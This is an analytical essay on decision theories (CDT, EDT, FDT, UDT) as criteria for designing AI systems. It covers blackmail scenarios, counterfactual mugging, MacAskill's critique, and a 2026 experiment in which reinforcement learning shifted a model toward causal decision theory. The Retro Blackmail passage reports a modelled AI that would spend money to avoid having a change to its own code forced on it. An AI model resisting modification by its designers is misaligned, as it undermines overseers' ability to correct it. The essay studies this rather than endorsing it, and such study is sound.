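Retro Blackmail depends on timing, and is easiest to understand after a simpler version. In that version, a researcher who is very good at predicting AIs obtains the code of a wealthy AI. He has a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He releases the virus only if he is sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an AI running CDT pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT designer who thought about such a threat in advance would build an AI that refuses to pay, and the researcher would then leave it alone.

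In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the AI's original code. The AI can rewrite itself after he obtains that code but before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account. The AI would clearly do better if it were the sort of agent that rewrites itself to refuse to pay. But an AI running CDT reasons that it can't change the old code the researcher is studying. If he is going to release the virus anyway, committing to refuse would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. So it leaves itself unchanged. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, and the AI pays. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, on one way of modelling its beliefs, the AI would even spend $49 million to avoid having the change forced on it.

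The example is a serious objection to installing CDT and trusting the AI to repair the damage. It is a weaker objection to judging designs by CDT, because the human designers write the original code before anyone can steal it. Even a CDT designer can therefore cause the researcher to find an AI that refuses. The designers lose this advantage only if the researcher made his forecast before they wrote the code, for instance by studying the designers themselves. In that case a CDT designer would build an AI that gives in to blackmail, and an FDT designer would build one that refuses.

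### Counterfactual mugging

The examples so far concerned whether a choice should get credit for things it does not cause. Designers can also disagree about whether to use everything they know. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which resembles Vaniver's coin bet with higher stakes. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

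Before the toss, an AI that would pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950 on average, while an AI that would refuse is worth nothing. As long as the predictor examines the AI the team builds, designers who follow CDT, EDT or FDT all build the AI that would pay.

Now suppose that the coin toss came before the team began work, and the team knows it landed tails. The predictor will collect $100 from the finished AI if it is willing to pay. Had the coin landed heads, she would have paid out $10,000 if she predicted that the team would build an AI that pays on hearing "tails". The CDT designer builds an AI that refuses, which saves $100. So does the EDT designer, who agreed with the FDT designer when the prediction came before the AI. Building an AI that pays might be evidence of what would have happened on heads, but the EDT designer knows the coin landed tails and gives that outcome no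 weight.

Only someone with an updateless standard builds the payer. That designer ranks plans by the probabilities that held before the toss, which still give "build a payer on hearing tails" an expected value of $4,950. Designers ordinarily have a practical reason to count every kind of run, because they don't yet know which kind lies ahead. This team already knows that the coin landed tails. Building the payer is certain to leave it $100 poorer, and it would have gained only if the coin had landed heads.

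Soares and Fallenstein separate the two ways in which Wei Dai's theory departs from CDT. The theory chooses a whole policy without first updating on observations, and it treats every instance of an algorithm as changing together. An agent that adds only the first idea to CDT refuses the simpler blackmailer but still pays in Retro Blackmail. A designer could accept either idea and reject the other, so a disagreement between "CDT" and "FDT" designers may be two separate disagreements.

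In practice, a team can compromise on the coin case by building an updateless AI whose prior already includes what the team knows. This AI refuses to pay for the toss the team knows it lost, but pays for tosses that nobody has yet observed. CDT and EDT designers should be happy with this whenever the predictor will examine the AI itself. A fully updateless designer should object, because by that designer's standard the team should not have put its knowledge of the toss into the prior. How much the AI's prior should contain therefore depends on the criterion, and the team faces this design decision even if nobody ever proposes a bet on a coin.

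### Other worlds and limited computers

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the choice of procedure depends on much more than the criterion. Besides the cancer gene and a world where FDT's followers are burned, he imagines that long-dead predictors have filled boxes for his daughter. He would hope she follows EDT or FDT if he did not know what was in the boxes, and CDT if he knew and she did not.

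The commenter who objected to the gene example also rejected the other two. The commenter preferred that a child follow FDT whether or not the parent knows what is in the boxes, and called the world of burnings "silly and unfair".

The example of the boxes supports MacAskill's argument less than he suggests, because it repeats the case where the prediction comes before the AI. As with the gene, hoping that the daughter follows EDT makes sense only by an evidential standard, because nothing she does affects what dead predictors put in her boxes. The commenter's reply makes sense only by an updateless standard, since a parent who knows that the boxes are full also knows that a child who takes both will get $1,000 more. MacAskill's two versions differ in what the parent knows, though the world could be exactly the same in both.

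The burnings are a better example because following FDT there causes a person's death, which every designer has a reason to avoid, however unfair the world may be. Real environments contain milder versions of the same problem. If customers or regulators distrust an AI because of how it reasons, that is a disadvantage of the design under any of the criteria.

Computing power limits the choice further. MacAskill says that even when he calculates an expected value, he does not consider every possible act and state of the world, because that would take years. MIRI's researchers do not dispute this. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that its equations would be intractable in the real world, and studies ideal agents in the expectation that limited ones would have similar strengths and weaknesses. Soares and Fallenstein likewise describe an ideal procedure that nobody could run. They think people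 who cannot define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to design rules of thumb for finding it in practice.

In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Abram Demski suggested that one can ask which output would be best for a given algorithm in a particular situation without asking which complete procedure an agent could feasibly run. FDT can then serve as a standard for assessing outputs. But a team building an AI still has to compare the procedures it could feasibly run, and two rough approximations may differ far more in how often they make ordinary mistakes than in how they treat predictors.

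### Dispositions that come from training

The calculations above assume that a team chooses how its AI will decide. But developers of large language models do not write a decision theory into them. The models pick up dispositions from text and further training, and these dispositions can include views about Newcomb's problem.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a set of questions that tests models on such problems. It has 407 questions with correct answers, about situations where others can predict an AI or where it meets near copies of itself, and 130 more about which choices a model favours. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the first group correctly, while random guessing would score 40%. So the best models can work out these cases. Which choices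 they favour is a separate matter, and a 2026 experiment shows that training can change this without anyone intending to teach decision theory.

In that experiment, which the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports, the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each response by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

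This scoring favours defection. Suppose that 8 of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages about −0.07 points. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to defection, even as cooperation becomes rarer. Yet a group scores 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. The score compares each response with the others while holding the others fixed, which is how CDT compares acts.

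After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed in the opposite direction. The change depended on the wording of the question. Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training, and in 18 of 20 afterwards, when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin. It never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem.

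The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on problems so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they note that later training might easily override the effect. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in realistic training, where the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker.

Still, none of the designers in this section would have chosen defection for AIs that will meet their own copies. Even a CDT designer would make such copies cooperate, as in Garfinkel's case of a team that builds both twins. Because the training scored each response separately, it produced defectors regardless of which criterion the researchers accept.

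## Can the best procedure itself decide which acts are rational?

Under MacAskill's global CDT, the best AI a team can build may act irrationally, as the Left-taker does when it sees the bomb. Defenders of FDT can avoid this result by first identifying the best procedure and then calling an act rational because that procedure would choose it. FDT would then be a criterion of rightness, although it would assess acts indirectly, as Hooker's rule-consequentialism does.

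### From procedures to acts

Garfinkel formulated a criterion of this kind in the 2019 forum discussion and called it R_UDT. Under R_UDT, an act is rational only if an agent would choose it by following the procedure that yields the most expected value over a lifetime. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, leaving the $1,000 behind is rational by this standard, because people who consistently do so end up richer. Garfinkel found R_CDT more plausible, but he thought academic decision theorists should care a lot about whether R_UDT is true.

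A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reached a similar criterion using only causal reasoning. CDT recommends building a one-boxer to face Newcomb's problem. The commenter read FDT as generalizing this to every problem, so that the right act is the one that an agent built on CDT's recommendation would take. An advantage of this version is that it avoids FDT's usual need to imagine a mathematical function giving a different output from its actual one.

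But the criterion's verdict depends on when the imaginary builder does the work, since CDT favours building a two-boxer once the predictor has filled the boxes. The criterion therefore needs a rule that places the builder before the prediction, and CDT doesn't supply one. The commenter suggested judging by "what you knew at the time", and pointed out that every decision theory needs some such standard, because a person who loses a favourable bet may still have acted rationally. With bets, however, the relevant time is the moment of choice, while in Bomb it would have to be earlier.

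R_UDT has a different weakness: the best lifelong procedure depends on what the world is like. If a predictor rewards followers of alphabetical decision theory richly enough, R_UDT implies that it is rational to choose an apple over a pear because "apple" comes first alphabetically.

The comparison with rule-consequentialism is also imperfect. In the rule-based theory that MacAskill sketches, the right rules are those that would produce the best outcome if all agents followed them. This theory and R_UDT disagree about a one-off prisoner's dilemma that nobody else will ever hear about, played against a stranger whose choice has no connection with one's own. The rule-based theory favours cooperating, because everyone does better if everyone cooperates. R_UDT favours defecting, because it counts only what the procedure does for the agent who follows it. A rule-consequentialist can therefore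 defend a costly act of obedience by appealing to fairness towards other people, whereas a defender of R_UDT has to explain why an agent should do something that makes things worse by that agent's own values.

### What MIRI's researchers were looking for

MIRI's researchers described their aim in different ways. Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a competitor to CDT and EDT, which they call the leading theories of rational action. Rob Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, denied that he and his colleagues were trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He named counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination as topics that reveal gaps in our understanding of good reasoning.

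In the forum discussion, Bensinger told Garfinkel that MIRI was more interested in criteria of rightness than in fully specifying an algorithm, which was partly why the theory's name refers to functions rather than algorithms. The theory is about which choice an agent makes in each situation, however the agent arrives at it. He acknowledged that MIRI's researchers often discuss algorithms, but said academic philosophers do too. For example, the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed step-by-step ways to deliberate in response to a problem called Death in Damascus, in which CDT gives no stable advice. Death waits in whichever city it predicts the agent will go to, so each city looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it.

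Bensinger also thought the same standard applies to a decision in a brain or an AI, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. Wei Dai's comment is compatible with this, because it distinguishes humans from AIs by their values.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who had started the discussion by inviting questions, gave a more practical account. Someone asked him why academic experts were sceptical, quoting the philosopher Hilary Greaves's doubt that MIRI's ideas were yet a rigorous alternative. Shlegeris guessed that academics were less interested in how to write down a decision theory that would lead to good outcomes if he built an intelligent agent that used it. He thought this question was fundamentally simple and should carry a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that most academic decision theorists are not asking it at all. Shlegeris was speaking only for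 himself, but the difference between his account and Bensinger's gives some support to MacAskill's complaint that it is unclear what FDT is supposed to assess.

The two accounts are compatible if a criterion must produce good outcomes to be acceptable. Bensinger placed MIRI's work in a tradition that the philosopher Preston Greene called "success-first" decision theory in 2018. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. In 1990, Edward McClennen wanted rationality to be an asset rather than a liability. Christopher Meacham's 2010 principle is more cautious. If we expect followers of one theory to end up richer than followers of another, we have some reason to favour the first theory, but not a conclusive one. Greene compares decision theorists to engineers who invent procedures and scientists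 who test how well those procedures work.

So some academic philosophers had been taking FDT's approach for decades. Schwarz complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned neither Gauthier nor Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", which FDT closely resembles. Bensinger agreed that their paper did a poor job of relating FDT to earlier philosophy.

MacAskill could accept what Gauthier says about dispositions, but he denies that an act is rational just because a rational disposition leads to it. A success-first theorist needs an argument that it is.

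### Demski's standard

Abram Demski proposed the most precise standard in the thread in his comments under MacAskill's post. He wrote that FDT was partly vague by design, because MIRI intended the name to cover a family of theories. He also thought the paper should have described a simple setting in which "fair" has an exact meaning. He said UDT is clearer, because "UDT gets the most utility" means that it has the highest expected utility by its own prior.

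A numerical example illustrates his answer to MacAskill's sandwich example. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance they will prefer avocado to hummus, and the sandwich they prefer is worth 1 to them and the other 0. Judged by their beliefs before tasting, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, while tasting both and choosing the better one has an expected value of 1.

Ranking policies by the prior and updating on the evidence give different advice only when what an agent would do after one observation affects how likely that observation is, or what the agent receives after another. The chance of coming to prefer hummus is 40% whatever the person plans to do in response. But if the predictor shows the simulated agent a bomb, the chance of seeing a bomb in Left is almost 1 for an agent who would then take Right, and 10⁻²⁴ for one who would still take Left.

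Demski represents such problems as single-player games in "extensive form", meaning trees that show every chance event and choice, what the player knows at each choice, and the final payoffs. UDT selects the plan with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree. CDT's advice corresponds to "subgame optimality", which requires each part of a plan to be best from the point where that part begins. The payoffs depend on chance and on what the player chooses, but never on the player's reasons, so such a tree cannot represent a world that punishes people for following FDT.

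This gives "fair" a clear meaning, but only by leaving out the unfair problems. Demski also acknowledges that the model does not cover games with several players. Nor does it cover uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which was a major reason MIRI developed these theories.

MacAskill objected that how well people do in possible worlds other than their own is not a compelling test of a theory, and that CDT and EDT could pass such a test too, depending on which worlds one is allowed to pick. Demski answers that the problem itself determines which worlds count. He says nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction". Bomb specifies a predictor and an error rate, so its construction starts before the prediction. If MacAskill had said only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, followers of CDT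 and EDT would have treated it as the same problem. Demski would consider it a radically different problem, with nothing in it to favour Left.

Schwarz prefers almost the opposite test. Replying to a reader of his post, he proposed comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Suppose someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. If we start from the demand, someone who pays loses $1 and someone who refuses is ruined. If we start before the blackmailer has decided whom to threaten, someone who would refuse will probably lose nothing.

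Schwarz says he can't prove his test is the better one. Demski's idea of a construction doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that an agent's earlier prospects matter to the choice it now faces. Vaniver, while defending FDT, admitted that this step needs justification and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be. A team that has not yet built its AI is at the start of the construction, but an AI that has read the predictor's note is already past that point.

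### Should a theory recommend itself?

Demski also tries to connect the team's point of view with the AI's. CDT and EDT are each best by their own standards, but he denies that this puts them on an equal footing with FDT. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would prefer FDT to their own theory in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, whereas followers of FDT would keep FDT. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions. He says that distinguishing carefully between these levels "does not block the level-crossing argument, it only clarifies it".

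Bensinger made a similar case to Garfinkel. He said that followers of CDT can foresee that they will make choices they regret, and that these choices can lose them any amount of value. They have to stop using CDT even to decide which rules to follow, rather than keep it and add some useful habits. CDT recommends replacing itself with son of CDT, which Bensinger considered an ugly hybrid. He asked why anyone who had gone that far would not simply adopt UDT.

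Philosophers call a criterion "self-effacing" if it recommends that people not use it to make decisions. Garfinkel agreed that R_CDT is self-effacing in some situations, but did not think this was much evidence against it. Utilitarianism may be self-effacing too, and most moral philosophers do not think this refutes it. Garfinkel also did not think that how elegant a criterion's recommended procedure is had much bearing on whether the criterion is correct.

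The comparison with ethics holds up well. A utilitarian whom people distrust for thinking like a utilitarian is in much the same position as someone whom a blackmailer targets for thinking like a follower of CDT. FDT does not always recommend itself, either. In MacAskill's world where people burn followers of FDT, FDT recommends switching to another theory if a follower can do so in time. FDT recommends itself only where others respond to what agents would do, not to how they think.

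Garfinkel saw a conflict between two attractive principles. The first, "Don't Make Things Worse", resembles Guaranteed Payoffs and holds that a decision is not rational if it will definitely make things worse. The second, "No Self-Effacement", holds that by the correct criterion it is never rational to stop following that criterion. No criterion satisfies both principles in every case. Garfinkel tentatively kept the first but was not sure that anyone could do much more than report their intuitions.

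Bensinger asked what justifies the first principle. If the justification is that following it is useful, he thought UDT was more useful. If people value it for its own sake, he doubted that a "warm glow of feeling causally efficacious" could outweigh the other things they care about. The same question applies to the second principle, No Self-Effacement. If it matters because agents with stable procedures get better results, global CDT already counts those results when it recommends the disposition.

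### When rational agents do worse

Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that people are sometimes better off being irrational. In one of his examples, Stormy threatens to reveal an indiscretion of Donald's unless he pays her. She knows that he will do better to pay than to expose her as a blackmailer and be disgraced himself. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Schwarz concludes that irrationality would be useful to Donald, not that refusing to pay would be rational. Once Stormy has made the threat, Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so Donald can only choose between paying her and being disgraced.

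Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably look for the rule that would earn an agent the most utility over its lifetime. But he doubts the answer is FDT, partly because the engineer could change the agent's values instead. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimize their combined sentence. When the clone stays silent, that total is 2 years if Twinky does the same and 10 if she confesses. When the clone confesses, it is 10 years either way. Silence is never worse, so Twinky can follow CDT and stay silent.

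Donald would also refuse to pay if he had enough pride. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

Wei Dai had observed that UDT makes agents altruistic towards their copies. Schwarz gives the agent that altruism directly, without changing its decision theory. This shows that an engineer need not choose FDT, although changing an AI's values has its own drawbacks. For example, a vengeful AI would want revenge even on people its vengefulness could not have deterred.

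Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, separates FDT from the criteria that resemble it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, and followers of FDT in this situation live much worse lives than followers of CDT.

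A reader objected that the story becomes inconsistent if every ancestor reasons the same way. Schwarz replied that he did not mean the connection between father and son to be certain. R_UDT and the criterion based on the agent CDT tells you to build both differ from FDT here, because neither the procedure the son follows nor any decision about how to build him can affect what his father did. Someone who accepts either criterion because its followers do well does not yet have a reason to accept FDT.

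### The dispute in 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived these objections in June 2026 in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. In one example, a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. FDT implies that someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off the leg, because people with that disposition are more likely to wake up. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT's defenders have confused two subjects: "Decision theories are theories of rationality, not of how to program an AI." The blogger adds that anyone interested only in programming should not claim to have a better decision theory than the philosophers do.

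One reader on LessWrong replied that this was an attempt to win by definition. The reply is fair about the label, because R_UDT is a claim about which acts are rational and so belongs to decision theory even in the essay's sense. But the essay also gives an argument that does not depend on the label. Its author distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational ones. Followers of FDT end up richer, but this supports FDT as a theory of rationality only for someone who already rejects that distinction.

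The essay is less convincing when it says that followers of EDT do best on average in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and so tend to be healthier. Another reader considered a population for whom smoking has a value of 1 and cancer has a value of −10. If followers of EDT have the lesion as often as everyone else, they get cancer just as often, and by abstaining they only lose the value of smoking.

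The July essay on commitment tries to keep FDT's advice without claiming that the acts it recommends are rational. It invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Parfit's hitchhiker, someone who has made this commitment still regards paying as irrational, but pays out of loyalty to their past self. On this proposal, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and a separate commitment theory covers how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally.

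This concedes most of MacAskill's distinction. The essay still favors the proposal over global CDT because it offers a single principle instead of separate assessments of acts, rules and characters, and covers situations that nobody anticipated. Its example is counterfactual mugging with a coin that was always bound to land tails. Someone who applies global CDT after learning the result refuses to pay, while someone who has made the great commitment pays.

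The essay is mistaken to call the commitment good by definition, because whether it would have been good to be committed before the toss is a separate question from whether it is good to commit oneself now. For a follower of CDT who already knows that the coin landed tails, a commitment that covers this toss simply costs $100. The author thinks the difference hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. The author also has doubts about the whole proposal, and expects that a full justification of FDT's advice will have to address the metaphysical questions that talk of commitment was meant to avoid.
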